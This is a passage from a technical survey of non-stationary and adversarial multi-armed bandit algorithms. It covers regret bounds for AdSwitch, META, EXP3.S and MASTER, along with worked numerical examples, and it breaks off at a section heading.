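By $s$ rounds after an alarm, the learner has made about 2α√s exploratory plays. If it detects every change promptly, these add up to at most 2α√((S+1)T) over the horizon, wherever the changes fall. Detection delays also grow as √s. After $s$ quiet rounds, the exploration sessions are about K√s/α rounds apart, so a detector that needs $m$ rewards from an arm takes about mK√s/α rounds. With α of order √(mK), both losses are of order √(mK(S+1)T), and this choice of α doesn't depend on S. The learner reacts more slowly to a change after a long quiet stretch, but there can't be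 many changes when the quiet stretches are long.

The argument depends on prompt detection, so it needs assumptions that AdSwitch doesn't. With M-UCB's detector, the learner must know a lower bound on the size of the jumps. Each stretch between changes must also last on the order of log(KT) + √(K log(KT)) times the square root of the previous stretch's length, or longer. For example, in a two-armed problem with a million rounds, a stretch of 500,000 rounds without a change must be followed by one of at least about 14,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. If a second change comes sooner, the learner may still be exploring too rarely to have noticed the first. With the GLR detector, the learner doesn't need to know the size of the jumps, but the theorem still requires enough space between changes.

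### Which changes deserve a response?

All of these bounds grow with S, which includes changes that do the learner no harm. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2023), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, count only the rounds at which a different arm becomes the best. Their algorithm has regret of order √(KT(S_best + 1)), up to logarithms, where $S_{\text{best}}$ is the number of such rounds, and it does not need $S_{\text{best}}$ as an input. Li and colleagues get a similar rate from diminishing exploration by checking after each alarm whether the old best arm still seems to be the best, and cancelling the restart if it does. Their version requires knowing the smallest gap between the best arm and any other.

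Even this count can greatly overstate the difficulty. Suppose arm 1's reward probability is always 0.5, while arm 2's alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 every 100 rounds. The best arm switches 99 times in 10,000 rounds, but a learner that always plays arm 1 earns only 50 less reward in expectation than one that always plays the better arm.

Suk and Kpotufe, working independently in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only changes that leave the learner with no acceptable arm. Write $\delta_t(a)$ for the amount by which arm $a$'s mean reward falls short of the best arm's in round $t$. Add up these shortfalls over an interval that begins in round $u$ and ends in round $v$. In their terms, the arm incurs significant regret there if

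$$\delta_u(a)+\delta_{u+1}(a)+\cdots+\delta_v(a)\;\ge\;\sqrt{K(v-u)}.$$

The right side is roughly what a learner can expect to lose in the worst case when it learns a problem of that length from scratch. An arm is safe if it has not incurred significant regret on any interval since the last significant shift. The next significant shift occurs in the first round when no arm is safe, though the interval of significant regret may differ between arms.

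In the two-armed example, arm 2 stops being safe after 49 rounds, since 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 and √(2 × 48) is just under 9.8. When arm 2 improves to 0.7 after round 5,000, arm 1 stays safe for another 48 rounds. A significant shift therefore occurs only if the improvement lasts longer than that, and if it is permanent, the shift comes 49 rounds after the change. If arm 2 had improved within the first 48 rounds, there would be no significant shift, because a learner could have played arm 2 from the beginning without losing much.

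A change can also alter every mean without requiring a restart. Suppose a holiday makes readers click more on everything, and the two probabilities rise from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.5. The gap between the arms is still 0.2, so arm 1 is as safe as before. Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, point out that such changes could happen in every round without ever causing a significant shift. A detector that tracks each arm's average would raise an alarm after each large change.

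### How to find only the significant shifts

META, the algorithm that Suk and Kpotufe propose, therefore tracks the accumulated difference in reward between pairs of arms instead of comparing an arm's rewards before and after a possible change. A shift that affects all arms equally doesn't change these differences. META picks at random among the arms it has not eliminated. If five remain, it multiplies the reward of the arm it plays by five and counts the rewards of the other four as zero, which gives the right differences on average. It eliminates an arm when another has beaten it by too much over some interval, and it restarts only when it has eliminated every arm.

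The learner has to play eliminated arms again to estimate the differences for them. For each length $m$ = 2, 4, 8 and so on, it starts a replay in the $s$-th round of an episode with probability $1/\sqrt{ms}$, and during those $m$ rounds it considers all arms again. An episode of length $n$ contains about 2√(n/m) replays of length $m$, and each loses about √(Km). The product is 2√(Kn) for every $m$, so summing over all lengths adds only a logarithmic factor. As with diminishing exploration, the learner needs no estimate of how many changes are coming, because the probability of starting a replay of a given length depends only on the time since the last restart.

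With $S_{\text{sig}}$ significant shifts, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\log^3(T)\,\sqrt{(S_{\text{sig}}+1)KT}.$$

The number of significant shifts is at most the number of best-arm switches, which is at most S. But the logarithms weaken the bound considerably at ordinary horizons. For T = 10,000, log³T is 781, so the bound exceeds T unless the constant is very small. Modifying the algorithm's threshold lowers the power of the logarithm somewhat.

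Researchers have extended the definition to other bandit problems, including contextual bandits and problems in which the learner only sees which of two arms did better. Nguyen and colleagues extend it to a continuum of arms, such as every price between £0 and £1. They assume Lipschitz rewards, meaning here that the mean rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between the arms. If nothing changes, a learner can divide the range into about $T^{1/3}$ bins, or 22 for 10,000 rounds, and treat each as one arm, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With unknown changes, it can't choose the number of bins in advance, because a stretch of only 1,000 rounds between changes calls for about ten.

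Their algorithm starts each episode with two bins for 8 rounds, then uses four for 64 rounds, eight for 512, and so on. It also schedules random replays with coarser bins, which need fewer rounds to find a large change. An arm now incurs significant regret on an interval of $n$ rounds when its shortfall reaches $\log(T)\,n^{2/3}$, and the regret is of order

$$(S_{\text{sig}}+1)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

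up to logarithms. This is the best possible rate, and the algorithm requires no knowledge of the changes.

### Measuring change by its total size

Counting changes makes little sense if the rewards drift. Suppose arm 2's reward probability climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 over 10,000 rounds. It changes every round, so S is 9,999 and √(KST) exceeds the horizon. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) instead limits the total size of the changes. The sum of each round's largest change in any arm's mean reward can be at most B, the variation budget from Zhang's result for rewards without noise. With noise, the best worst-case regret is of order $(KB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, unless the budget is very small.

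A learner that restarts every τ rounds shows where this rate comes from. Relearning the arms adds regret of about √(Kτ) per restart, or T√(K/τ) in total. The best arm may also drift between restarts, which adds total regret at most of order Bτ. The two terms are equal when τ is $(T\sqrt K/B)^{2/3}$, and each is then $(KB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For the steady climb, with B = 0.4, each term is about 430.

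Besbes and colleagues use B to set the restart times, but the learner doesn't need to know it. Ortner shows this by adapting AdSwitch slightly, so that it ends episode ℓ only if the means have varied by at least √(ℓK log T/T) during the episode. If there are N episodes, adding up these amounts gives, up to a constant,

$$N^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{K\log T}{T}}\;\le\;B.$$

A small budget therefore allows few restarts. During the steady climb, AdSwitch would restart at most about six times, although the mean changes 9,999 times. Substituting the largest possible N into the bound √(NKT log T) gives $(KB\log T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. According to Auer, Chen and colleagues, AdSwitch and the algorithm for contextual bandits both achieve the better of the two rates without modification. META does too.

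The measures can disagree widely, as the examples show for two arms and 10,000 rounds:

| Environment | Changes | Best-arm switches | Significant shifts | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 halfway through | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Arm 2 climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 | 9,999 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Arm 2 alternates between 0.49 and 0.51 every 100 rounds | 99 | 99 | 0 | 2.0 |
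| Both arms rise or fall together by 0.2 every 100 rounds | 99 | 0 | 0 | 19.8 |

Work from 2026 refines the rate for learners that do know the budget. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) covers rewards that depend linearly on an action's features, with coefficients that drift over time. Its bounds have the best possible dependence on the horizon and the amount of drift, up to logarithms, even if the available actions differ from round to round. Zhang adds a second budget, Q, which limits the sum over all rounds of the largest variance of any arm's reward. For a learner that knows both budgets, the best worst-case regret is, within one logarithmic factor,

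$$\min\Big\{T,\;K+\sqrt{KQ}+(KQBT)^{1/3}+\sqrt{KT}\,\min\big(B,\sqrt B\big)\Big\}.$$

When rewards are very noisy, Q is proportional to T, and the third term becomes the familiar $T^{2/3}$ rate. The last term doesn't contain Q and is the same as in the result without noise. What a learner can achieve at low noise without knowing the budgets is still an open problem.

### What a prior-free learner gives up

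AdSwitch doesn't beat the √T lower bound for a single unannounced change. With one change, its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, as is the worst-case regret of a learner that knows S = 1. For one or more changes, not knowing the number therefore adds at most logarithmic factors to the worst-case rate.

The exception is S = 0. A learner that knows there will be no changes can use UCB and keep its regret of order log T when the gaps are fixed, whereas AdSwitch has to keep probing. In the two-armed example with a million rounds and no change, UCB has a regret of about 130. AdSwitch, with the constants in Besson's code, has a regret of about 7,400, of which 1,100 comes from learning that arm 2 is worse and the rest from probes.

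No algorithm can remove this difference in order. Zhang's frontier implies that an algorithm can't keep its regret below a power of log T when nothing changes and also keep it to order √T, up to logarithms, after every possible single change. A compromise is still possible, but an algorithm that limits its regret to order $T^{0.4}$ when nothing changes must allow for regret of order $T^{0.6}$ if an arm improves. Someone who thinks a change is unlikely might well prefer this compromise to AdSwitch's guarantee.

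### Is dynamic regret the right target?

All these results compare the learner with the best arm in each round. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, object that this comparison can make an optimal learner look bad. In their example, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 in every round. Arm 2's reward probability is either 0 or 1, and in each round it is redrawn with probability $q$, with both values equally likely.

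If $q$ = 1, the coin decides arm 2's reward in every round, and earlier rewards don't help predict the next one. The learner can't distinguish arm 2 from an arm that always gives a reward with probability 0.5, so its best choice is to play arm 1 and earn 0.8 per round. But dynamic regret compares the learner with a player who knows the result of each toss. That player earns 1 in half the rounds and 0.8 in the others, or 0.9 on average, so the optimal learner has a dynamic regret of 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. If arm 2 is instead described as having a fixed reward probability of 0.5, the same learner with the same rewards has a regret of zero.

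When $q$ is close to 0, the best single arm is also a poor standard, because a learner could match it and still be far from optimal. Arm 2 keeps the same probability for long periods, so a good learner can earn nearly 0.9 per round by tracking its changes, while always playing arm 1 earns 0.8.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy argue that this way of thinking also leads to algorithms that explore too much. Thompson sampling draws a value for each arm's mean from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. Several versions for changing environments draw a value for arm 2's current probability. When $q$ is near 1, that draw is 1 about half the time, so they play arm 2 in about half the rounds and lose 0.15 per round compared with staying on arm 1. The learner gains nothing from learning a probability that will be different in the next round.

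To fix this, they define change by what a learner can experience. A bandit is stationary if the distribution of rewards from any sequence of actions doesn't depend on when the learner takes them. By this definition, the example with $q$ = 1 is stationary. A related paper, *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), also uses a benchmark other than the best action of each round, and its algorithm explores less when the environment changes quickly.

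Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, come closest to a reply, although they discuss predictive sampling and not the paper on definitions. They still compare the learner with the best action in each round, but their bound on regret per round depends on how predictable that action is. They measure this by the entropy rate of the sequence of best actions, which is the average amount of new information needed per round to identify the best action. With $q$ = 1/1,000 in the example above, the entropy rate is about 0.006 bits per round, so a learner may be able to track the best action. With $q$ = 1 it is a full bit, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. For such cases Min and Russo compare the learner with a less demanding sequence of actions that has a low entropy rate, such as always playing arm 1.

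Another simulation uses two arms that share rapid swings in reward, while the difference between them changes slowly. In one run of 1,000 rounds, the best arm changed only five times. The regret of every algorithm tested depended on how fast the difference changed and hardly at all on the shared swings, which supports ignoring changes that don't affect the difference between arms.

The objection is strongest when changes are frequent, but the worst-case bounds are weak there anyway. Under Suk and Kpotufe's definition, the example with $q$ = 1 has a significant shift roughly every 200 rounds, or about 50 in 10,000 rounds, even though no restart could help the learner. Without its logarithms and constant, their bound is then about 1,000, the same as the dynamic regret of the optimal learner. But with only a few abrupt changes, a learner can come close to the best arm of each round over a long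 horizon, and dynamic regret does separate good learners from bad ones.

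## Can an algorithm adapt when an adversary chooses the rewards?

An algorithm can adapt if the adversary fixes all the rewards before play starts, as Mengxiao Zhang proved in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (September 2026). Marinov and Zimmert had already shown in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (2021) that no algorithm can do so if the adversary can react to the learner's choices.

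### Competing with a sequence of arms

In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) made no statistical assumptions about the rewards. They had in mind problems like routing data packets through a network, where each route's performance may not follow a stable distribution. In their model, the adversary fills in a table of rewards with one row per round and one column per arm. Each reward can be any number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one entry in each row.

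A reward table chosen by an adversary has no change points, because there is no distribution to change. The learner therefore aims for low switching regret, where S limits the number of switches in the benchmark sequence, not the number of changes in the environment. The rewards can change in every round even if the best sequence switches only once.

Every table of rewards has a best sequence of arms for each number of switches S, and the aim is a regret of order √((S+1)KT) against all of these sequences at once. The guarantee has to weaken as S grows. If fair coin tosses set each reward to 0 or 1 in a table with two arms and 10,000 rounds, the best sequence with unlimited switches would collect about 7,500, but no learner could expect more than 5,000. AdSwitch's guarantee falls short of this aim, even for random rewards, because it has no smaller bound of √(KT) against the best single arm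 when the distributions change.

The learner also has to randomize. UCB makes no random choices, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out every play in advance and, in each round, assign a reward of 0 to the arm UCB will play and 1 to every other arm. With two arms, UCB then earns nothing over T rounds, while always playing one of the arms would earn at least T/2.

### EXP3.S

Auer and colleagues' algorithm, EXP3.S, keeps a weight for every arm. It usually picks an arm with probability proportional to its weight, but with a small probability γ it picks one uniformly at random.

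Like META, it gets estimates that are right on average by dividing each observed reward by the probability of the play that revealed it and counting the rewards of all other arms as zero. If the learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.05 and gets a reward of 1, the estimate for arm 2 in that round is 20. With $\hat x_i$ for the estimate and $W$ for the sum of all weights, the update is

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\;w_i\,e^{\eta\hat x_i}+\frac{e}{KT}\,W,$$

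where the learning rate η equals γ/K. The second term gives every arm a small share of the total weight, as in Fixed Share.

The regret bound has two parts, which pull η in opposite directions:

$$\frac{(S+1)\log T}{\eta}+\eta KT,$$

up to constants. The first part is the price of slow reactions. The shared weight keeps each arm's fraction of the total above roughly 1/(KT), so an arm that becomes the best has to multiply its fraction by up to KT to take over. Each unit of reward by which it leads adds about η to the logarithm of its relative weight. The learner therefore loses about log(KT)/η each time the best sequence switches.

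The second part is the loss from random exploration and noisy estimates. The learner explores at random in a fraction γ = ηK of rounds and can lose up to 1 each time. If it explored less at the same η, an arm's estimated reward could exceed 1/η, and a single observation could multiply the arm's weight by more than *e*. The noise in the estimates adds a loss of the same order.

The best learning rate is of order √((S+1) log T/(KT)), which depends on S. The table gives the bound that Auer and colleagues prove, with its constants, for two arms and a million rounds:

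| η tuned for | Regret against the best sequence with 0 switches | With 9 switches | With 99 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 switches | 15,400 | 73,700 | 657,000 |
| 9 switches | 25,200 | 45,100 | 244,000 |
| 99 switches | 71,500 | 77,900 | 141,000 |

No row is best in every column. When S is unknown, one can tune η for zero switches, as Auer and colleagues suggest, but the regret bound then grows in proportion to S + 1 instead of √(S+1).

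### Letting a master choose the learning rate

An obvious remedy is to have a second bandit algorithm, the master, choose among several copies of EXP3.S with different learning rates. But only one copy can play in each round, so the master does not observe how the others would have done.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) implemented this idea in *Hedging the Drift* and called it "bandit-over-bandit". They used it to choose the window of sliding-window UCB, but it also works for EXP3.S. The method divides the horizon into blocks of H rounds. At the start of each block, the master picks a setting, and the base learner starts from scratch with that setting. At the end of the block, the master records the block's total reward as the setting's reward. The master is EXP3, which is EXP3.S without the shared weight.

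The restarts keep the comparison fair by making a setting's reward in a given block the same regardless of which settings the master chose earlier. Without them, the reward would also depend on data left over from those earlier settings.

But the restarts are also expensive. As with any learner that restarts every H rounds, relearning the arms adds a regret of about T√(K/H) in total. Longer blocks reduce this loss but give the master fewer chances to learn. It makes only T/H choices, each worth up to H in reward, so its regret is about

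$$H\sqrt{\frac TH}=\sqrt{HT}.$$

The two losses are equal when H = √(KT), where each is $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. For two arms and a million rounds, each block has about 1,400 rounds and each loss is about 37,600, compared with 1,414 for the optimal order √(KT), leaving out logarithms and constants.

As Qian and Wei report, bandit-over-bandit with EXP3.S has switching regret of order

$$K^{1/4}T^{3/4}+\sqrt{(S+1)KT}.$$

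The first term remains even if the best sequence never switches. It stops mattering only when S + 1 is above √(T/K), which is about 700 switches in this example.

### An adversary that reacts

Marinov and Zimmert prove that an adaptive adversary makes the ideal guarantee impossible. In their construction, one arm is safe, and in each phase a different arm is secretly the best. The secret arm is better than the safe one by Δ/8, and the remaining arms are worse than the safe one by 7Δ/8. To find the secret arm, the learner has to play the unsafe arms on the order of K/Δ² times. The adversary counts these plays and starts a new phase, with a new secret arm, just before the learner has enough evidence.

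Searching through a phase therefore costs the learner about K/Δ compared with the safe arm, and it gets nothing in return. Suppose the learner guarantees a regret of at most C√(KT) against any single arm. The adversary then sets Δ to about (S/C)√(K/T), which makes S complete searches too expensive. With constant probability, the learner gets stuck in a phase that it can't afford to finish, plays the safe arm, and loses Δ/8 per round. Its regret against the best sequence with S switches is of order

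$$\Delta T=\frac SC\sqrt{KT}.$$

If C is a constant, this is S√(KT), while the optimal order is √(SKT). With S = 100, the learner's regret is ten times the optimal order. Choosing a larger C lowers this regret but raises the regret against single arms.

The theorem holds even if the learner hears about every new phase as it begins, so an unknown change time isn't the obstacle. Qian and Wei prove a similar result for a learner that knows S, with two arms and no noise. Arm 1 always gives 1/2. Arm 2 gives 0, except that the adversary sometimes raises it to 1. The adversary divides the horizon into S/2 epochs and looks at how often the learner's algorithm would play arm 2 in each, on average:

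- If the answer is N plays or more, arm 2 stays at 0 for the whole epoch, and the learner loses at least N/2.
- If the answer is below N, the adversary finds the stretch of M rounds in which the learner is least likely to play arm 2, and raises arm 2 to 1 there. As soon as the learner plays it, the adversary puts it back to 0.

The adversary chooses M and N so that MN = T/S. An epoch of 2T/S rounds then contains 2N stretches of M rounds, so the adversary can pick a stretch in which the learner's expected number of plays of arm 2 is less than 1/2. With probability at least 1/2, the learner never plays arm 2 in that stretch and loses M/2. If it does play arm 2, it gains only 1/2 before the improvement in that arm disappears.

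If the learner probes often in at least three quarters of the epochs, its static regret is of order SN. Otherwise, its dynamic regret is of order SM. The adversary can vary M and N to force the product of the two regrets to be at least of order ST. A static regret of order √T therefore implies a dynamic regret at least of order S√T.

Bandit-over-bandit also loses its guarantee against adaptive adversaries, although EXP3 and EXP3.S each have one. Marinov and Zimmert explain that EXP3's guarantee holds when the adversary reacts to past choices but not to the current one. The master's current choice lasts for a whole block, so an adaptive adversary can observe the base learner's plays and change the rewards before the block ends.

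### What a fixed table makes possible

An oblivious adversary can't withdraw an improvement in response to the learner finding it. The learner can then stay on the improved arm and collect more reward than the best single arm, which makes its static regret negative. Qian and Wei use this negative regret to offset the regret from exploration.

Their introductory example has the same two arms and √T epochs of √T rounds. In each epoch, arm 2 gives 1 for a single stretch of up to half the epoch and 0 otherwise. For a million rounds, this means 1,000 epochs of 1,000 rounds. At the start of each epoch, the learner chooses between two plans. It can stay on arm 1, or it can play arm 2 with probability $T^{-1/4}$, about one round in 32, and follow arm 2 for as long as it gives 1. The expected regrets per epoch are as follows, where the figures for probing are upper limits:

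| Rounds in which arm 2 gives 1 | Staying: static regret | Staying: dynamic regret | Probing: static regret | Probing: dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 400 | 0 | 200 | −168 | 32 |

Staying is better when the good stretch is short, because the learner misses little, and probing is better when it is long, because it lowers both regrets. The learner doesn't know the length in advance, but it can adjust the probabilities of the two plans based on past epochs, using Blackwell approachability, a method for keeping several running totals low at the same time.

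In February 2026, Qian and Wei extended this to any number of arms. Their algorithm has static regret of order √(KT) and dynamic regret of order √((S+1)KT) in the same run, up to logarithms. It needs the number of changes S as an input, and the rewards must be noiseless and constant between changes. Without noise, the algorithm can measure its surplus accurately enough to offset the regret from exploration. With noise, detecting changes would add more regret, and their static regret bound would no longer be optimal.

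### Mengxiao Zhang's algorithm

Mengxiao Zhang removes these restrictions. The algorithm works for any table that the adversary fixes in advance, and for every S its expected switching regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{(S+1)KT}\,\log^4T.$$

The learner has to know K and T, but not S. It starts with a low learning rate and looks for evidence that a higher one would work better, without ever estimating S or the times of the switches.

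The main learner is a version of EXP3.S with a starting rate of $\eta_1=L/\sqrt{KT}$, where $L$ is $8 \log T$ rounded up. In every round, the algorithm tosses a fair coin. On heads, it picks an arm from the main learner's distribution $q$ and uses the result to update the main learner. On tails, it leaves the main learner unchanged and runs a test.

The tests check for periods in which some fixed arm clearly beats the main learner. Since the start and length of such a period are unknown, the algorithm starts a small learner, called a challenger, on every dyadic interval. Dyadic intervals come from cutting the horizon into pieces of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. Any stretch of rounds splits into a modest number of them. For example, the first 5,000 rounds split into intervals of 4,096, 512, 256, 128 and 8 rounds. The best sequence with S switches therefore splits into at most a constant times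 (S+1) log T intervals, with a single arm in each.

Each challenger can recommend either an arm or following the main learner. There are about 2T challengers, so each must add almost no penalty when following the main learner is the right choice. Each one starts with a weight of T/(T+1) on following the main learner and divides the remaining 1/(T+1) among the arms. The starting penalty for following the main learner is therefore proportional to log((T+1)/T), which is about 1/T. The penalty for recommending a particular arm is proportional to log(K(T+1)), but the proof counts it only where the arm's advantage is large enough to offset it.

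The challengers have random learning rates because the right rate depends on how large an advantage there is to find. If the main learner's rate is η, a challenger's rate is αη/U, where α = 1/L² and U is a random number between 0 and 1. Half of the challengers have a rate of at most 2αη, and one in ten has a rate above 10αη. The algorithm can detect large advantages at almost any rate. Small ones require a high rate, so it detects them less often, but it also loses less by missing them.

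**The credit.** In a test round, the algorithm moves a little probability from $q$ towards the arms that the active challengers recommend. It picks an arm $i$ from the resulting distribution $p$ and adds

$$\ell_i\Big(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\Big)$$

to a running total called the credit, where the loss $\ell_i$ is 1 minus the reward. Suppose $q$ gives arm 1 a probability of 0.90 and the challengers reduce it to 0.88. If arm 1 has a loss of 1 in that round and arm 2 a loss of 0, playing arm 1 adds 0.0227 to the credit and playing arm 2 adds nothing. The average is 0.88 × 0.0227 = 0.02, which is exactly how much the shift in probability lowers the expected loss. The learner gets this estimate although it sees only one arm.

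When the credit reaches 4ηKT, the algorithm doubles η, restarts the main learner, removes all the challengers and resets the credit to zero.

On average, the credit equals the extra reward the tests have earned over the main learner, so the algorithm's regret is the main learner's regret minus the credit. A stage with rate η adds at most ηKT to the regret through exploration and noise, and the next stage, at twice the rate, adds at most 2ηKT. A completed stage provides a credit of 4ηKT, which is more than the two combined. Even if the tests lose reward in the final stage, the net addition to the regret is at most 2η₁KT, or 2L√(KT), however often the rate doubles.

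The main learner could also react too slowly without the credit ever reaching the threshold. Zhang shows that this can't do much harm while η is low. If the main learner falls far behind the best sequence, some arm must beat it on the intervals that make up that sequence, and enough challengers have a suitable rate to turn this advantage into credit. Low credit therefore limits how far behind the main learner can be. Once η exceeds η₁√(S+1), the ordinary EXP3.S bound is good enough. The algorithm doesn't need to calculate η₁√(S+1), which appears only in the proof.

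The theorem establishes how the regret grows, but the algorithm would not adapt at ordinary horizons. For two arms and a million rounds, log⁴T is about 36,000, so the bound is far larger than T. The starting rate, 0.078, is already higher than the best rate for 99 switches. The first doubling requires a credit of about 628,000, but the tests can accumulate at most about 800 on average because they move so little probability. With these constants, the average credit can reach the threshold only if the horizon exceeds about ten trillion rounds.

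### Why both theorems can be true

Marinov and Zimmert's adversary ends a phase when the learner has played certain arms often enough. Nobody can write that moment into a table beforehand because it depends on the learner's random choices. An adversary who knows the algorithm can calculate the probability that the learner will play arm 2 in a given round, but can't predict with certainty whether it will.

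In the example with two arms and no noise, the learner's result depends heavily on whether the adversary is adaptive. Suppose an epoch has 20,000 rounds, arm 2 gives a reward of 1 for 1,000 of them, and the learner probes it about once in 1,000 rounds. Its failed probes lose about 10 in the epoch, compared with staying on arm 1. If the adversary fixed the rewards in advance, the learner finds the improvement with a probability of 63% and spends an average of about 370 rounds on the improved arm. This gains it about 184, so it ends up well ahead of arm 1. If the adversary is adaptive, the same probing gains at most 1/2 per epoch, so the learner ends up slightly behind arm 1.

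Mengxiao Zhang's proof relies on the fixed table in the same way. The best sequence and its dyadic intervals are fixed before the learner's first random choice, and the test results can't influence the rewards the main learner receives later. An adaptive adversary could make an arm worse as soon as the challengers began to favour it, so the credit might never build up.

### Low regret on every interval

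A more ambitious goal is low regret on every interval of rounds, not only over the whole horizon. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) calls an algorithm strongly adaptive if its regret on any interval of $n$ rounds is close to the best possible for a problem of that length, which is of order √n for a fixed number of arms.

"Strongly Adaptive Online Learning" shows that under full feedback, where the learner sees every arm's reward after each round, an algorithm can keep its regret on every interval to about the square root of the interval's length, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm runs a copy of an ordinary learner on every dyadic interval, so about log₂ t copies are active in round $t$, and it gives more weight to copies that have done well. It therefore also has low regret against the best sequence of arms with S switches, for every S. Such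 a sequence plays a single arm on each of S + 1 intervals, and the square roots of their lengths add up to at most √((S+1)T), where T is the number of rounds.

Under bandit feedback, strong adaptivity is impossible, even if the adversary fixes the rewards in advance. Suppose arm 1 always gives 1/2, arm 2 always gives 0, and the learner's expected regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000. The learner then plays arm 2 at most 2,000 times on average. Among the 4,000 consecutive intervals of 250 rounds, there is at least one in which it plays arm 2 an average of at most 0.5 times. If arm 2 instead gives 1 throughout that interval, the learner still has at least a one-half probability of never playing it there. Its expected regret on the interval is therefore at least 62, compared with √250 ≈ 16.

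This doesn't contradict Mengxiao Zhang's theorem, which bounds only the regret over the whole horizon. The best sequence of arms in this example switches twice, and √(3KT) is about 2,450 for two arms. A learner that misses the whole interval loses only 125.

A small amount of extra feedback makes strong adaptivity possible. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible*, study a learner that can query two arms per round instead of one. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{Kn}$, up to logarithmic factors, on every interval of $n$ rounds, and they show that this rate can't be improved in general.

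## Can any existing learner be made adaptive, including in reinforcement learning?

AdSwitch, META and ADA-ILTCB+ each handle one kind of problem, and each needed its own design and proof. A wrapper would be more convenient because it would let a learner built for a fixed environment cope with changes, without altering the learner. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed such a wrapper, MASTER, for bandits and many kinds of reinforcement learning. Its claimed regret grows with the number of changes at the best possible rate, but other researchers dispute the proof, and its tests for change can't raise an alarm within any realistic horizon. Later wrappers use ordinary change detectors and are easier to run, but their guarantees need stronger assumptions.

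### Two quantities to watch instead of every policy

In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the immediate reward and the situation the learner faces next. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the learner's current state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. In the episodic version, T now counts episodes, each with H steps. A policy specifies an action for every state at every step.

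Even a small MDP with 10 states, two actions and five steps has $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, policies. AdSwitch probes every arm, and ADA-ILTCB+ samples policies from a distribution chosen to control the accuracy of its reward estimate for every policy. Wei and Luo point out that standard reinforcement learning algorithms don't maintain such a distribution.

Wei, in *Optimal Dynamic Regret for Bandits without Prior Knowledge*, explains why the learner can do without it. Let $f_t^\star$ be the best policy's expected reward in round $t$, $R_t$ the reward the learner receives, and $\tilde f_t$ the learner's current estimate of what the best policy earns. The regret then splits into two sums:

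$$\sum_t\big(f_t^\star-\tilde f_t\big)+\sum_t\big(\tilde f_t-R_t\big).$$

The learner can see every number in the second sum, which grows if the learner's reward falls short of its estimate. The first sum grows only if the best available reward rises above the estimate. If arm 2 in the two-armed example drops from 0.3 to 0.1, neither happens, so the learner can safely ignore the change.

The base learner, the one inside the wrapper, must therefore supply the estimate $\tilde f_t$ and meet two conditions in a fixed environment. The estimate must almost never be below the best policy's expected reward, and its average excess over the learner's rewards in the first $t$ rounds must be at most some known $\rho(t)$, usually of order $1/\sqrt t$. UCB meets both if its highest index serves as the estimate. In the two-armed example, this index falls towards 0.5 as UCB plays arm 1. To cover gradual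 drift as well, both conditions must still hold approximately when the environment has changed by no more than $\rho(t)$ in total. According to Wei, later work by Wang shows that a learner with low regret in the ordinary sense can also supply a suitable estimate.

### How MASTER looks for changes

MASTER divides time into blocks of doubling length. In each block, it runs one copy of the base learner on the whole block and further copies on randomly chosen shorter intervals. If $\rho(t)$ is $1/\sqrt t$, a block of 1,024 rounds looks like this, leaving out every other length:

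| Length of the copy | Possible intervals | Probability of a copy on each | Expected number of copies | Combined learning loss, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 256 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 32 |
| 64 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 | 32 |

A copy that runs for $n$ rounds loses about $\sqrt{n}$ while it learns. As with META's replays, each length therefore adds the same loss, and all lengths together add only a logarithmic factor. When several copies cover a round, the shortest one chooses the action and the others pause. The short copies are there to detect large changes, like AdSwitch's short probes.

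MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fails. The first test treats the lowest estimate $\tilde f$ since the block began as a ceiling on what any policy should earn if nothing has changed. When a copy finishes, the test fails if the average reward during that copy's interval exceeds the ceiling by more than a set margin. The second test fails if the rewards received since the block began fall short of the estimates by too much on average.

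Suppose arm 2 improves to 0.7 without the learner noticing. The oldest copy continues to play arm 1, and the ceiling stays a little above 0.5. A copy that starts after the change has no old data, so it tries both arms, comes to prefer arm 2 and earns nearly 0.7 per round, which exceeds the ceiling. The new copy's ordinary learning thus replaces forced exploration. However, MASTER can restart needlessly. If both arms improve by 0.2, the rewards exceed the ceiling even though the best arm is the same.

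### Regret for bandits and MDPs

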